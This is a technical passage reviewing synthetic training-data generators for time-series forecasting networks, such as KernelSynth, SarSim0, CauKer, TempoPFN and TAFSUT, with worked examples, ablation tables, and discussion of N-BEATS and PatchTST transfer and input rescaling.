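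KernelSynth can generate seasonal shapes and smooth movements that ForecastPFN cannot, but it cannot produce skewed values, counts or long runs of exact zeros. Because it multiplies kernels rather than series, every series it generates is Gaussian once the kernel is fixed. It also cannot generate short-memory series such as $y_t=0.9\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, in which the correlation between two values falls to 0.35 after ten steps and keeps falling. Its shortest RBF scale is a tenth of the series, or about 100 steps, so everything in a KernelSynth series changes slowly apart from repeating patterns and independent noise. It cannot generate a random walk either, because no sum or product of its kernels has a random walk's covariance. Ansari and colleagues themselves write that data from Gaussian processes are "not representative of all real-world time series".

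### SarSim0: from poles to a series

Oreshkin and colleagues chose the SARIMA family for their simulator, which the conference version of their paper calls SarSim. Drawing random coefficients and computing the series step by step usually fails, because arbitrary coefficients tend to make the values grow without limit.

To avoid this, SarSim0 draws the poles of the process and calculates the coefficients from them. Write $L$ for the operator that shifts a series back by one step, so that $Ly_t=y_{t-1}$. The autoregressive part of the model then factorises as

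$$1-\phi_1L-\dots-\phi_pL^p=\prod_{i=1}^{p}(1-u_iL).$$

The complex numbers $u_i$ are the poles. Each one contributes a component that changes in size by a factor of $|u_i|$ per step, so the process is stable if all the poles lie inside the unit circle. A pair of complex poles produces an oscillation whose period is 360° divided by the angle of the pole.

Take a pair of poles with radius 0.9 and angles of plus and minus 30 degrees. Multiplying out gives

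$$(1-0.9e^{i30^\circ}L)(1-0.9e^{-i30^\circ}L)=1-1.559L+0.81L^2,$$

so the simulated process is $y_t=1.559\,y_{t-1}-0.81\,y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$. The second row of the table follows a single shock of size 1 through this process. The third row does the same after changing −0.81 to −1.05.

| Steps after the shock | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients 1.559, −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.62 | 0.66 | −0.53 | −0.86 | −0.35 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
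| Coefficients 1.559, −1.05 | 1.00 | 1.38 | −0.65 | −1.73 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 0.49 | −2.00 |

In the stable process, the effect oscillates with a period of 12 steps and shrinks to 28% of its size with each cycle. The other process has poles of radius $\sqrt{1.05}\approx1.025$, so its swings grow by 2.5% per step, and its cycle lasts about 9 steps. Over the 6,000 values in a series generated by SarSim0, the swings would grow by a factor of about $10^{63}$. This difference between the processes is easier to see from their poles than from their coefficients.

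The full procedure for one seasonal process is as follows:

1. Draw the season length $s$ between 0 and 52, and the number of terms of each kind. There are up to 10 autoregressive terms, 3 moving-average terms and 2 seasonal terms of each type.
2. With probability one half, drop the ordinary autoregressive terms. Otherwise drop the seasonal ones.
3. Draw a radius and an angle for each pole. The radius is uniform between 0 and 0.9 for ordinary autoregressive poles and between 0 and 0.1 for seasonal ones.
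4. Multiply out the factors to get the coefficients.
5. Fill the first few values and shocks with normal random numbers, and compute the rest one step at a time. Each new value is a fresh shock plus the weighted recent values and shocks and the seasonal terms $\Phi_1y_{t-s}+\Phi_2y_{t-2s}+\Theta_1\varepsilon_{t-s}+\Theta_2\varepsilon_{t-2s}$, without the terms that step 2 dropped.
6. Integrate the result, which means replacing it with running totals.

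Step 6 supplies the long-lasting structure. With a single pole, even at the maximum radius of 0.9, the effect of a shock decays by 99% within 44 steps. Ordinary integration, $y_t\leftarrow y_t+y_{t-1}$, makes temporary effects permanent. The values in the stable row, including the steps that the table omits, add up to 3.98, so after integration the same shock permanently raises the level of the series by 3.98. Seasonal integration, $y_t\leftarrow y_t+y_{t-s}$, makes each value recur every $s$ steps, while later shocks gradually change the seasonal pattern.

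Full integration would make every series drift like a random walk, so SarSim0 partly undoes the ordinary integration with a fractional difference of random order $d'$ between 0 and 1. For $d'=0.4$, the new value is the current value minus 0.4 times the previous one, minus 0.12 times the value two steps back, minus 0.064 times the value three steps back, and so on. The series then has integration order 0.6, so shocks fade, but far more slowly than in an autoregressive process.

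As a result, the latest observation should affect the forecast differently under each prior. Suppose sales on the last day of the context are 20% above the usual pattern. In a ForecastPFN series, the excess is independent noise, so it hardly changes the best forecast for the next day once the curve is clear. In a SarSim0 series with integration order near 1, most of an unexpected jump stays in the level. A network trained on SarSim0 series therefore has to learn to infer from the context how much of a recent unexpected change will last. Learning this would barely improve a network's forecasts of ForecastPFN series.

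### Why the two kinds of autoregressive term do not mix

Dropping one set of autoregressive terms in step 2 looks wasteful, since real series often depend on both yesterday and the same day last week. The reason is that two stable parts can add up to an unstable whole. Consider two ordinary poles at 0.9, which give the coefficients 1.8 and −0.81, and a single seasonal pole of 0.1 with a season of 12. Each part is stable by itself, and all the radii are within SarSim0's limits. Together they give

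$$y_t=1.8\,y_{t-1}-0.81\,y_{t-2}+0.1\,y_{t-12}+\varepsilon_t,$$

which grows by about 10% per step. The combined polynomial does not split into an ordinary factor and a seasonal factor, so checking the two sets of poles separately gives no guarantee. Oreshkin and colleagues add that its stability region has an awkward shape and is numerically thin, so that small changes in the coefficients can push a pole across the unit circle.

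The textbook SARIMA model multiplies the two polynomials instead of adding their terms. The product is stable whenever both factors are, so this form would also avoid instability. The coin toss is simpler, and its drawback is modest because the moving-average and integration steps can still combine ordinary and seasonal effects within one series.

### Two seasons at once

Hourly electricity load has a daily cycle whose strength depends on the day of the week. A SARIMA process with a single season cannot reproduce this, so a second stage, called SARIMA-2, combines two independently simulated processes. One is a fast base series $y^{(b)}$ and the other a slow envelope $y^{(e)}$, which the program stretches to the time scale of the base. Each of the following combinations has probability one half:

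$$\text{additive: } y_t=y_t^{(b)}+y_t^{(e)},\qquad\qquad \text{multiplicative: } y_t=\left(1+\omega\,\tilde y_t^{(e)}\right)y_t^{(b)}.$$

In the multiplicative version, $\tilde y^{(e)}$ is the envelope rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the depth $\omega$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With $\omega=0.4$, the daily swings are 1.4 times their normal size on the day when the envelope is highest and 0.6 times on the day when it is lowest. The additive version shifts the level of the series from day to day without changing the size of the swings.

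The season lengths come from a list of six pairs. One pair has 24 for the base and 7 for the envelope, for hours within a day and days within a week. Another has 7 and 52, for days within a week and weeks within a year. The other four combine a seasonal process with a non-seasonal one. When a seasonal envelope multiplies a non-seasonal base, the volatility of the resulting series rises and falls regularly. Half of all series go through SARIMA-2, and the others keep a single season.

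### Noise that depends on the level

Up to this point all the randomness comes from normal shocks. Real demand data often have long runs of zeros, and web traffic has bursts far outside the range of a normal distribution. The last stage of SarSim0 therefore converts the level of the series into a rate and draws random values at that rate:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_0\,\frac{y_t-\min y}{\max y-\min y},\qquad \eta_t\sim\text{noise distribution with rate }\lambda_t.$$

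The program chooses with equal probability between three distributions and leaving the series unchanged.

**Poisson** noise produces counts. The base rate $\lambda_0$ is drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and 100, so half of the series have a peak rate below about 3.2. If $\lambda_0=0.2$, the rate halfway between the series' minimum and maximum is 0.1, and 90% of the values there are zero, as with a spare part that rarely sells. If $\lambda_0=100$, values near the peak are around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and values a quarter of the way up are around 25 with a standard deviation of 5.

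**Generalised gamma** noise produces positive values with adjustable bursts. The generator draws a value from a gamma distribution whose standard deviation ranges from 14% to 100% of its mean, and raises it to a random power between 0.5 and 1.5. Powers above 1 make the upper tail heavier, although the paper's appendix states the reverse.

Lognormal noise gives the most extreme series. The logarithm of each value is normal with mean $\lambda_t$ and a standard deviation between 1 and 3. At 3, the mean is 90 times the median, so a few very large values dominate the series. Oreshkin and colleagues cap $\lambda_0$ at 5 for this noise because the mean would otherwise become too large to handle numerically.

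Both older generators can also combine two seasons, but neither can produce the counts, runs of zeros and extreme bursts that the noise stage adds. Oreshkin and colleagues projected 60-month windows from the M4 competition and from the simulator onto a two-dimensional map, where the real and simulated windows largely overlapped. To find what the simulator still misses, they ranked the real windows by how isolated they were from the simulated ones. The most isolated windows had sudden level shifts, single spikes or outages, or calendar effects that do not recur at a fixed interval. The simulator misses the first two because its coefficients stay constant throughout a series and the shocks behind the level are normally distributed. The overlap is weaker evidence of what the simulator covers, because it comes from one dataset and short windows, and a two-dimensional map discards most of the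 detail in a series.

### Speed and the number of distinct series

Several projects have timed these generators, on different machines and at different lengths. *SynForecast* (2026) compares 32 generators. KernelSynth takes about 88 milliseconds to generate a series of 1,000 values, 101 times as long as the median generator. A series of 9,919 values takes 8.2 seconds and 5.7 GB of memory. The time therefore rises about 93-fold for a tenfold increase in length, which is closer to quadratic growth than to the cubic growth that the factorisation would eventually impose. *TempoPFN* (2025), a later synthetic-only model, reports speeds for its own versions of the older generators.

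Oreshkin and colleagues present their speed comparison only as a graph, but their training figures give a lower limit on SarSim0's speed. They trained one network, N-BEATS, for 250,000 steps with 4,096 new series per step, or 1.02 billion series in about 16 hours.

| Generator | Measured by | Series length | Series per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSynth | *SynForecast* | 1,000 | 11 |
| KernelSynth | *SynForecast* | 9,919 | 0.12 |
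| Kernel-based | *TempoPFN* | 2,048 | 0.32 |
| ForecastPFN | *TempoPFN* | 2,048 | 35 |
| SarSim0 | implied by N-BEATS training | 6,000 | at least 17,800, on a machine with eight GPUs |

SarSim0 generates series several orders of magnitude faster than the kernel-based generators, though the hardware differs too much for exact ratios. Part of this speed comes from computing 256 series in parallel, with the same parameters but different starting values and shocks. SarSim0 parallelizes across series because each value in a SARIMA series depends on earlier ones, so the time steps within a series cannot all be computed simultaneously.

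ForecastPFN avoids KernelSynth's problem because its formulas give every time step directly. Oreshkin and colleagues rewrote its code to process many series together, which made it 14.6 times faster on average and brought it close to SarSim0's speed. Statistical tests on 50,000 series found no difference between the old and new versions. The researchers then trained networks on ForecastPFN's series with the same settings as for SarSim0's, so any difference in accuracy must come from the series themselves, not from how many there are.

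The comparison with KernelSynth is less controlled. Ansari and colleagues originally generated 1 million series. Oreshkin and colleagues generated 10 million, stored them on disk, and found it impractical to produce more. In a training run of a billion examples, a network would see each stored series about a hundred times. Each stored series also has only 1,024 values, so a forecast of 512 steps can use at most 512 past values, while SarSim0 supplies up to 4,096. When a network forecasts better after training on SarSim0 than on KernelSynth, the cause may be the recipe, the number of series or their length.

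*Chronicle* (2026) keeps the idea behind KernelSynth but uses less computation. It adds and multiplies functions of time directly, without building a covariance matrix, and generates a series of about 32,000 values in 1 to 3 milliseconds. *Reverso* (2026) keeps the Gaussian process but uses a linear trend as the mean for half of the series. *Chronos-2* (2026) still uses KernelSynth, alongside autoregressive and exponential-smoothing generators.

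The number of series also overstates their variety. Each set of SarSim0 parameters generates 256 series, so the billion series represent only a few million different processes. KernelSynth has a similar limit. A fifth of its series use a single kernel from a bank of 31, and another fifth use two kernels, which can be combined in fewer than 2,000 ways.

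## Combining generators, and which ingredients matter

ForecastPFN, KernelSynth and SarSim0 each omit patterns that real series contain, so later designers combined many generators in one training set. In Bayesian terms, the prior becomes a weighted sum of the generators' priors, and the network must infer from the context which generator best explains a series.

If the context is informative, adding a generator reduces an ideal forecaster's accuracy only slightly. Suppose one of eleven equally weighted generators suits a real series, and each observation multiplies the odds in its favour by 3, the average rate in the earlier two-model example. Its odds start at 1 to 10 and rise to about 2.7 to 1 after three observations and 5,900 to 1 after ten. The loss of accuracy is larger when the context is short or the generators are hard to tell apart. A real network also has limited capacity and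 training time, and each new generator leaves less of both for the others, so only experiments can show whether a given mixture helps.

### CauKer: series built from other series

CauKer generates several related series at once. *TempoPFN*, which uses it as one ingredient, describes the procedure. The program draws a random graph without loops, in which arrows lead from parent series to child series. Series without parents come from Gaussian processes, as in KernelSynth, but with a random trend or occasional impulses as the mean. Each child is a weighted sum of its parents, passed through a nonlinear function such as a sine, a sigmoid or a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Here is a small example with two parents:

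| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A, a cycle | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| Parent B, a trend | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 A − 0.5 B | 0.60 | −0.09 | −1.02 | −0.11 |
| Child, after the ReLU | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both parent series are smooth, but the child series has a run of exact zeros, which KernelSynth cannot produce. TempoPFN generates 21 linked series per graph but uses each one as a separate training example. The network therefore does not learn from the links between them, and the graph only makes the shapes more varied.

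Tabby, an open pretraining recipe from 2026, also trains on the separate channels. Si Salem and colleagues describe its generator, CauKerV2, as an extension of CauKer with a broader set of base processes. Tabby trains on real series as well as simulated ones, so its accuracy doesn't show how well a model trained only on CauKerV2 data would forecast.

### One series through TempoPFN's pipeline

*TempoPFN* counts ten generators, although its ablation tables list eleven. Four are adapted from earlier work: ForecastPFN's generator, KernelSynth, CauKer, and a broader Gaussian-process generator that can add spikes at regular intervals. The new ones produce patterns that these four miss. One generates sawtooth waves, which rise slowly and drop at once, or the reverse, like an inventory that runs down gradually and is restocked in a day. Step, spike and anomaly generators supply sudden breaks, and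 another sums sine waves whose size and frequency drift. A further group uses audio software. Its rhythm generator triggers short pulses at different subdivisions of a common beat, which produces patterns like the load on a server running several scheduled jobs.

The most elaborate new generator simulates a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes random change in continuous time. The series is pulled towards a mean $\mu$ while random shocks push it away, and it switches between two regimes with different settings. In small time steps of length $\Delta=0.01$, the rule is

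$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\theta_r(\mu_r-y_t)\,\Delta+\sigma_r\sqrt{\Delta}\;\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $r$ is the current regime, $\theta$ the strength of the pull and $\sigma$ the volatility. Suppose the program draws $\theta=3$, $\mu=-2$ and $\sigma=0.3$ for the calm regime and $\theta=0.2$, $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1.5$ for the volatile one. If the series stands at 1, its next move in the calm regime is −0.09 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. In the volatile regime the average move is only 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so over short stretches the series resembles a random walk. If the probability of staying in a regime is 0.99, each regime lasts 100 steps on average. The generator can also add trends and seasonal waves to both the mean and the volatility.

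An augmentation program then distorts many of the finished series. It draws two to five of six categories of transformation and applies one transformation from each in a fixed order, with optional mixing before and after. Our SDE series might pass through these steps:

1. **Mixing.** The program averages it with a step series, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.
2. **Structure.** A shock of size 4 hits at a random time and decays exponentially. With a time constant of 10 steps, about 1.5 of it remains ten steps later.
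3. **Seasonality.** Weekend values shrink by a fifth.
4. **Measurement.** Every value above the 90th percentile is set to that percentile, as if a sensor had reached its limit. This is called censoring.
5. **Finishing.** The program rescales the series slightly and adds weak noise.

The resulting series has regimes, plateaus, a shock, a weekly pattern and a ceiling, a combination that no single generator in the collection would produce. Other draws reverse a series in time, turn it upside down, differentiate it or round it to a few levels. During training, the program takes a random stretch of up to 2,048 values, splits it into context and future at a random point, and deletes some of the context in patterns modelled on the gaps in GIFT-Eval's data.

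### One series through TAFSUT's pipeline

TempoPFN mixes finished series, while TAFSUT builds each series from interchangeable parts. TAFSUT's final mixture has 24 components, each with its own selection of parts. Many components start from an atomic function, Si Salem and colleagues' term for a short curve through a few random anchor points. The program limits the height of each anchor and the slope between neighbours, and it can make the curve end at its starting value so that it repeats without a jump.

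For example, a daily cycle might have anchors every 6 hours, heights between −10 and 10, and a slope of at most 1 per hour. The curve starts at 0 and must return to 0 after 24 hours.

- At hour 6, the anchor can lie anywhere between −6 and 6. Suppose the program draws 5.
- At hour 12, it can lie at most 6 away from 5 and no higher than 10, which leaves −1 to 10. Suppose the draw is 8.
- At hour 18, it has to be within 6 of both 8 and the final 0, which leaves 2 to 6. Suppose the draw is 3.

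Repeating this curve gives a demand pattern that peaks at midday. The program then applies further layers in a fixed order, and each component uses only some of them. The table shows two hours of an example series that uses most of the layers.

| Layer | Monday, midday | Sunday, midday |
|---|---|---|
| Daily curve | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Weekly calendar that suppresses Sundays | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Slowly varying amplitude, currently 1.1 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
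| Trend, currently 1.2 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Autocorrelated residual | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Random count with this mean | 13 | 0 |
| Recording limit of 12 | 12 | 0 |

The order of the layers changes what a closure does. In the example, the calendar removes only the daily curve, so the trend still produces some sales on Sundays, and about 37% of hours with a mean of 1.0 have a count of zero. If the program applied the closure after the trend and the residual, every Sunday hour would have a count of zero.

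The calendars are latent, meaning they repeat at random periods and aren't tied to actual dates. Other layers add lasting level shifts, persistent regimes, volatility that rises after large shocks, and bursts in which one event makes the next more likely. These layers produce the level shifts and isolated spikes that SarSim0 misses. TAFSUT can generate similar spikes as recurring events, one-off shocks or recording errors, so a network has to use the rest of the context to predict whether a spike will return.

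The last 5% of the mixture bypasses all these layers. It consists of five simple processes, such as counters that only go up until they reset and stocks that cannot exceed a capacity.

### Removing one generator at a time

The simplest ablation removes one ingredient and retrains the network. Oreshkin and colleagues removed SARIMA-2, the stage of SarSim0 that combines two processes with different time scales. They trained PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments, for 250,000 steps. Without SARIMA-2, its error (MASE) on GIFT-Eval rose 10.5%, from 0.838 to 0.926. Removing the noise stage had mixed effects. The SARIMA-2 result fits with a weakness of TempoPFN, which forecasts poorly on high-frequency series with several seasonal cycles. *TempoPFN* describes richer generators for such series as a natural next step.

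TempoPFN reports the most extensive ablation. It trained the same network for 500,000 steps on the full mixture, on each generator alone, and on the mixture with one generator missing. All scores are errors on GIFT-Eval relative to Seasonal Naive's.

| Generator | CRPS, this generator alone | CRPS, all but this one | MASE, all but this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CauKer | 0.600 | 0.656 | 0.928 |
| Broader Gaussian process | 0.632 | 0.591 | 0.830 |
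| KernelSynth | 0.638 | 0.611 | 0.885 |
| ForecastPFN | 0.715 | 0.617 | 0.885 |
| SDE | 0.815 | 0.729 | 1.031 |
| Sine waves | 0.868 | 0.628 | 0.899 |
| Audio rhythms | 0.953 | 0.642 | 0.911 |
| Sawtooth | 1.187 | 0.628 | 0.900 |
| Spikes | 1.215 | 0.645 | 0.936 |
| Anomalies | 1.310 | 0.630 | 0.897 |
| Steps | 2.199 | 0.640 | 0.927 |
| *Full mixture* | | *0.577* | *0.842* |

The full mixture has the lowest CRPS, and a generator's score when used alone does not reliably predict its value in the mixture. Training on steps alone produces by far the worst forecaster, but removing them from the mixture raises CRPS by 11%. The broader Gaussian-process generator is second best alone, yet removing it raises CRPS the least, probably because KernelSynth and CauKer supply similar series. Removing it also lowers MASE from 0.842 to 0.830, although *TempoPFN* describes every generator as beneficial.

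Removing the SDE generator has the largest effect and the one that is hardest to explain. It raises CRPS by 26%, to 0.729, which *TempoPFN* takes as a sign that networks need training on noisy, mean-reverting series. But a network trained on CauKer alone, without any SDE series, scored 0.600, so SDE series are not necessary for a good score. The network that scored 0.729 was trained on CauKer and nine other generators, and SDE series seem to offset some harm that those nine do. Four of the nine produce forecasters worse than Seasonal Naive on their own, and their series consist largely of flat baselines, ramps and abrupt events. Without SDE series, the mixture has fewer examples of ordinary irregular fluctuation, and the network may treat real fluctuation as one of these events. No experiment has tested this explanation, but training on CauKer and SDE series alone would test it directly.

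CauKer alone beats ten of the eleven reduced mixtures. The full mixture's lead over CauKer depends on the augmentations, since the mixture scores 0.610 without them. The evidence for diversity is weaker than the best overall score suggests, because a single varied generator scored nearly as well as the whole collection.

### The same generators on two networks

TempoPFN's generator ablations all use one architecture. Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Pick*, trained two small networks, Moirai-Small and Chronos-T5-Mini, from scratch on data from each of eleven generators. Every training set had one million series of 1,024 values. They also trained both networks on an equal mixture of all eleven generators and on a million windows of real data. The table gives CRPS on GIFT-Eval relative to Seasonal Naive.

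| Training data | Content | Moirai-Small | Chronos-T5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSynth, extended | Gaussian processes with trends | 0.734 | 0.936 |
| ETS | exponential smoothing models | 0.820 | 1.976 |
| Waveform | sawtooth, square and triangle waves | 0.870 | 1.328 |
| SDE | mean reversion with regimes | 0.910 | 0.981 |
| StepFunction | plateaus and transitions | 0.958 | 1.048 |
| TSI | trend, season and irregular part | 0.969 | 1.195 |
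| ARIMA | autoregression, sometimes seasonal | 0.988 | 1.128 |
| fBm | fractional noise | 1.036 | 1.681 |
| GARCH | clustered volatility | 1.055 | 1.108 |
| Chaotic | Lorenz and Mackey–Glass systems | 1.154 | 1.842 |
| TimeSynth | mixed oscillations and autoregressions | 1.194 | 1.153 |
| Equal mixture | all eleven | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Real series | 126 datasets | 0.814 | 0.791 |

The choice of generator changes the error by a factor of 1.6 for Moirai-Small and 2.1 for Chronos-T5-Mini. The ranking of generators also differs between the two networks. Exponential smoothing is the second-best generator for one and the worst for the other, so the results of an ablation on one architecture may not hold for another.

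Of the single generators, KernelSynth gives both networks their best results. This agrees with TempoPFN, where the three best generators are all based on Gaussian processes. But this version of KernelSynth is broader than the original. It has 41 kernels, including one whose correlations decay exponentially, as in a simple autoregressive process. It also gives half of the series a random mean function, which can be a random walk. These additions are aimed at the original's two gaps, described earlier, and they make this version a small mixture itself.

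The equal mixture matched KernelSynth on Moirai-Small. On Chronos-T5-Mini, KernelSynth's MASE was 10.2% higher than the mixture's (95% interval 5.5% to 15.2%), but the difference in CRPS was too small to be certain. Only about 91,000 of the mixture's series came from KernelSynth, so replacing the other 909,000 with series from generators that do worse alone caused no clear loss and improved MASE for one network. This is better evidence for diversity than the TempoPFN ablation, because the number of series stayed the same and the result held for two architectures.

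The intervals come from resampling forecasting tasks, so they do not include variation between training runs. Each single-generator network was trained only once. Nagpal and colleagues repeated training three times for some of the training sets, and the standard deviation of CRPS was between 0.010 and 0.016. TempoPFN's runs were not repeated, but if they vary by roughly the same amount, the increase of 0.014 after removing the broader Gaussian-process generator could be chance, while the increase of 0.152 after removing the SDE generator is very unlikely to be.

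All the synthetic-only networks in this study are too weak to match Seasonal Naive on MASE, whereas TempoPFN reached 0.842 even in its shortened ablation runs. The best mixture for a small network trained on a million series may differ from the best for a larger network trained for longer.

*Corpus Composition Matters* also calls training on a single generator brittle and mixtures of generators stronger. But it describes the same two networks and the same collection of 11 generators with 11.2 billion time points, so it is not independent support.

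### Augmentations

TempoPFN tested its augmentations only as a package, so the results cannot show which of the many transformations helped, or whether some did harm. Adding the whole package lowered CRPS from 0.610 to 0.577 and MASE from 0.875 to 0.842. CRPS improved by 8.3% at medium horizons, 3.3% at short ones and 1.9% at long ones.

Si Salem and colleagues tested individual augmentations on TAFSUT. They trained each variant for 400 epochs, averaged its last five checkpoints, and measured two errors on each of three test sets (samples from GIFT-Eval, samples from fev-bench, and simulated series). Removing mixup, which blends training series, raised all six errors. The best strength of mixup depended on the error measure. Removing point masking, which hides individual past values, gave the lowest errors of any variant on the fev-bench sample. Because the five checkpoints come from a single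 run, their spread does not measure variation between runs.

When Si Salem and colleagues deleted values from the test series, masking did sometimes help, depending on the benchmark and the pattern of gaps. TempoPFN also trains with artificial gaps. With 90% of the context missing, its median CRPS rose by about 4%, compared with more than 11% for TiRex, a recurrent network trained partly on real data. Their architectures also differ, so masking may not explain the smaller increase. The results suggest that masking helps a forecaster handle missing data but can reduce its accuracy somewhat when the data are complete.

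### Realism

Nagpal and colleagues object to choosing generators by how closely their output resembles real series, because resemblance and usefulness for training are different properties. The ablations give them some support. Mixup helps, even though few real series look like a weighted average of two unrelated processes, while masking imitates a common defect of real data and has no consistent benefit. TempoPFN's step series are useless alone but valuable when combined with other generators. A training series does not need to look real as a whole. It can help by teaching the network one behaviour that other generators leave out, such as staying at a new level after a jump.

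Realistic details in a recipe may still matter a great deal, and the model family alone is a poor guide to how useful a generator will be. The ARIMA generator in *Mix, Don't Pick* belongs to the same family as SarSim0, but networks trained on it have MASEs of 1.43 and 1.92, against 0.838 for PatchTST trained on SarSim0. Only 30% of the ARIMA generator's series have a seasonal component, and it has no equivalent of SarSim0's SARIMA-2 or noise stage. The recipe is only one possible cause of the gap, because SarSim0's networks were also trained on far more series, the architectures differ, and the MASE formulas may too.

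Removing a generator changes many properties of the training data at once, which makes it hard to isolate the one that mattered. *Structure, Dimensionality, and Distribution Shape* (2026) extends CauKer so that a designer can vary the three properties in the paper's title separately. Small adjustments to a broad mixture seem to matter little. In TAFSUT's comparison of eleven versions of its generator, errors on real series stayed within 1.4% of the reference version's.

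### Quantity

Training longer on the same mixture helps. TempoPFN's CRPS fell from 0.577 after 500,000 steps to 0.533 after 3 million, a larger gain than the augmentations brought. This did not require more distinct series. TempoPFN stores about 10 million series and trains on at least eight GPUs, each processing 40 series per step, so the full run draws each stored series about a hundred times, usually with a different cut and split. SarSim0 generates new series throughout training, and no published comparison with TempoPFN isolates the effect of that difference.

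Classification experiments compare quantity with variety more directly. *Mantis* (2025) trained a network on different collections and used its internal representations to classify series from the 128 datasets of the UCR archive. Accuracy was 78.8% with 100,000 CauKer series, 78.3% with 100,000 real series, and 79.2% with 1.89 million real series, some of which came from the archive's own training sets. A nineteenfold increase in real data added less than one percentage point. Forecasting may need more data than this, because it requires a network to extrapolate series and not just tell them apart.

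## N-BEATS, PatchTST and other architectures trained on the same simulations

The backbone affects how easily a forecaster learns the patterns in its training data, which may be why the same generators ranked so differently across Nagpal and colleagues' two networks. This section covers N-BEATS, PatchTST, Chronos's T5 and TempoPFN's recurrent network, which turn a context into a forecast in very different ways.

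### N-BEATS: subtracting what is already explained

N-BEATS consists of blocks of fully connected layers. In such a layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, passed through a ReLU. Each block returns a reconstruction of its own input, called the backcast, and a partial forecast. The next block receives only what the backcast left over, and the network adds up the partial forecasts:

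$$\hat x_\ell=B\,f(x_\ell),\qquad \hat y_\ell=G\,f(x_\ell),\qquad x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell-\hat x_\ell,\qquad \hat y=\sum_\ell \hat y_\ell .$$

Here $x_1$ is the context, $f$ stands for the block's layers, and $B$ and $G$ are matrices of learned weights. Suppose the context is a rising line plus an alternating pattern, and the first block picks out the line:

| | Past values | Next two values |
|---|---|---|
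| Context | 11, 10, 13, 12 | |
| Block 1 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 14, 15 |
| Input to block 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | |
| Block 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Sum of partial forecasts | | 15, 14 |

A trained network need not divide the work this neatly, because the loss depends only on the final sum.

The version that Oreshkin and colleagues trained on SarSim0 has ten blocks, each with three layers of 1,024 units. Each of the 4,096 positions in the context has its own weights, so the network has to learn from examples that a peak 30 steps before the end means the same as a peak 31 steps before the end. That would be a serious handicap with a few thousand real series, but a fast simulator can supply as many examples as the training budget allows.

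### Why the input needs rescaling

A network's constants are in the units of its training data, so the rule it learns can be useless for series on a different scale. Suppose a network trained on series that fluctuate around 50 has learned to predict the next value as $5+0.9\,y$, where $y$ is the last value. This pulls the forecast gently back towards 50. For a series at 5,000, the same rule predicts an immediate drop to 4,505, and for a series at 0.5, it predicts a jump to 5.45, about eleven times the current level.

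In their 2020 study of transfer between real datasets, Oreshkin and colleagues divided each input window by its largest value and multiplied the forecast by the same number. This scaling made no significant difference when they trained and tested N-BEATS on the same dataset, but it prevented what they call catastrophic failure when the target dataset's scale differed greatly from the source's.

Dividing a series by its maximum does not remove its level. The values 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 become 0.998, 0.999 and 1, so the network has to detect very small differences. PatchTST uses reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which subtracts the context's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and undoes both steps on the forecast. The same three values become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

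For TAFSUT, Si Salem and colleagues also apply the inverse hyperbolic sine after standardising. This function is nearly linear around zero and logarithmic further out. A value one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.88, and a value 30 standard deviations above it becomes only 4.09, so a large spike no longer dwarfs the rest of the series.

With any of these methods, a simulator does not have to cover every unit of measurement. It only needs to produce realistic shapes.

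### The first transfer experiments, on real data

N-BEATS transferred between datasets several years before anyone trained it on SarSim0. Oreshkin and colleagues trained it on the M4 competition's 100,000 real series and applied it unchanged to five other collections. They also trained DeepAR, a recurrent network popular at the time, on M4 and applied it in the same way to four of these collections. For those four, the table compares the transferred networks with networks trained on the target collection and with Theta, the statistical method that won the M3 competition.

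| | M3 (sMAPE) | Tourism (MAPE) | Electricity (ND) | Traffic (ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS trained on the target | 12.37 | 18.52 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| N-BEATS trained on M4 | 12.44 | 18.82 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| DeepAR trained on the target | 12.67 | 19.27 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepAR trained on M4 | 14.76 | 24.79 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Theta | 13.01 | 20.88 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Lower scores are better throughout. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Normalised deviation (ND) divides the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all outcomes.

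N-BEATS forecast M3 and Tourism almost as accurately without training on them as it did with that training. M3 resembles M4 in its subject areas and sampling frequencies, so electricity use and road traffic were harder tests, and accuracy dropped more on them. The network tested on those two collections had trained only on M4's 414 hourly series.

In another run, the researchers trained a network on monthly economic series instead of hourly data. They used interpolation to stretch the yearly cycle from 12 steps to 24, the length of the daily cycle in hourly data. The network scored 0.09 on Electricity, the same as the network trained on real hourly series, but a much worse 0.26 on Traffic. For Electricity, then, a cycle of the right length was enough even though the training data came from an unrelated field, and training on simulated data relies on the same kind of transfer.

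DeepAR's results suggest that the choice of backbone matters. When DeepAR and N-BEATS both trained on the target data, DeepAR's error was 2% higher on M3 and 4% higher on Tourism. When both trained on M4 instead, the gaps grew to 19% and 32%. Each result came from an ensemble of 30 networks, so an unlucky run is unlikely to explain the gaps. The experiment does not show which part of DeepAR's design was responsible.

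These forecasters were also more specialised than current ones. Each sampling frequency had its own N-BEATS ensemble, with five random initialisations for each of six context lengths, whereas a single N-BEATS trained on SarSim0 handles every frequency.

### Do the blocks adapt to each series?

Oreshkin and colleagues argue that N-BEATS transfers so well because it learns a rule during training for estimating parameters from each series, which the frozen network then applies one block at a time. A statistical method such as ARIMA instead estimates its parameters by a fixed rule that people designed.

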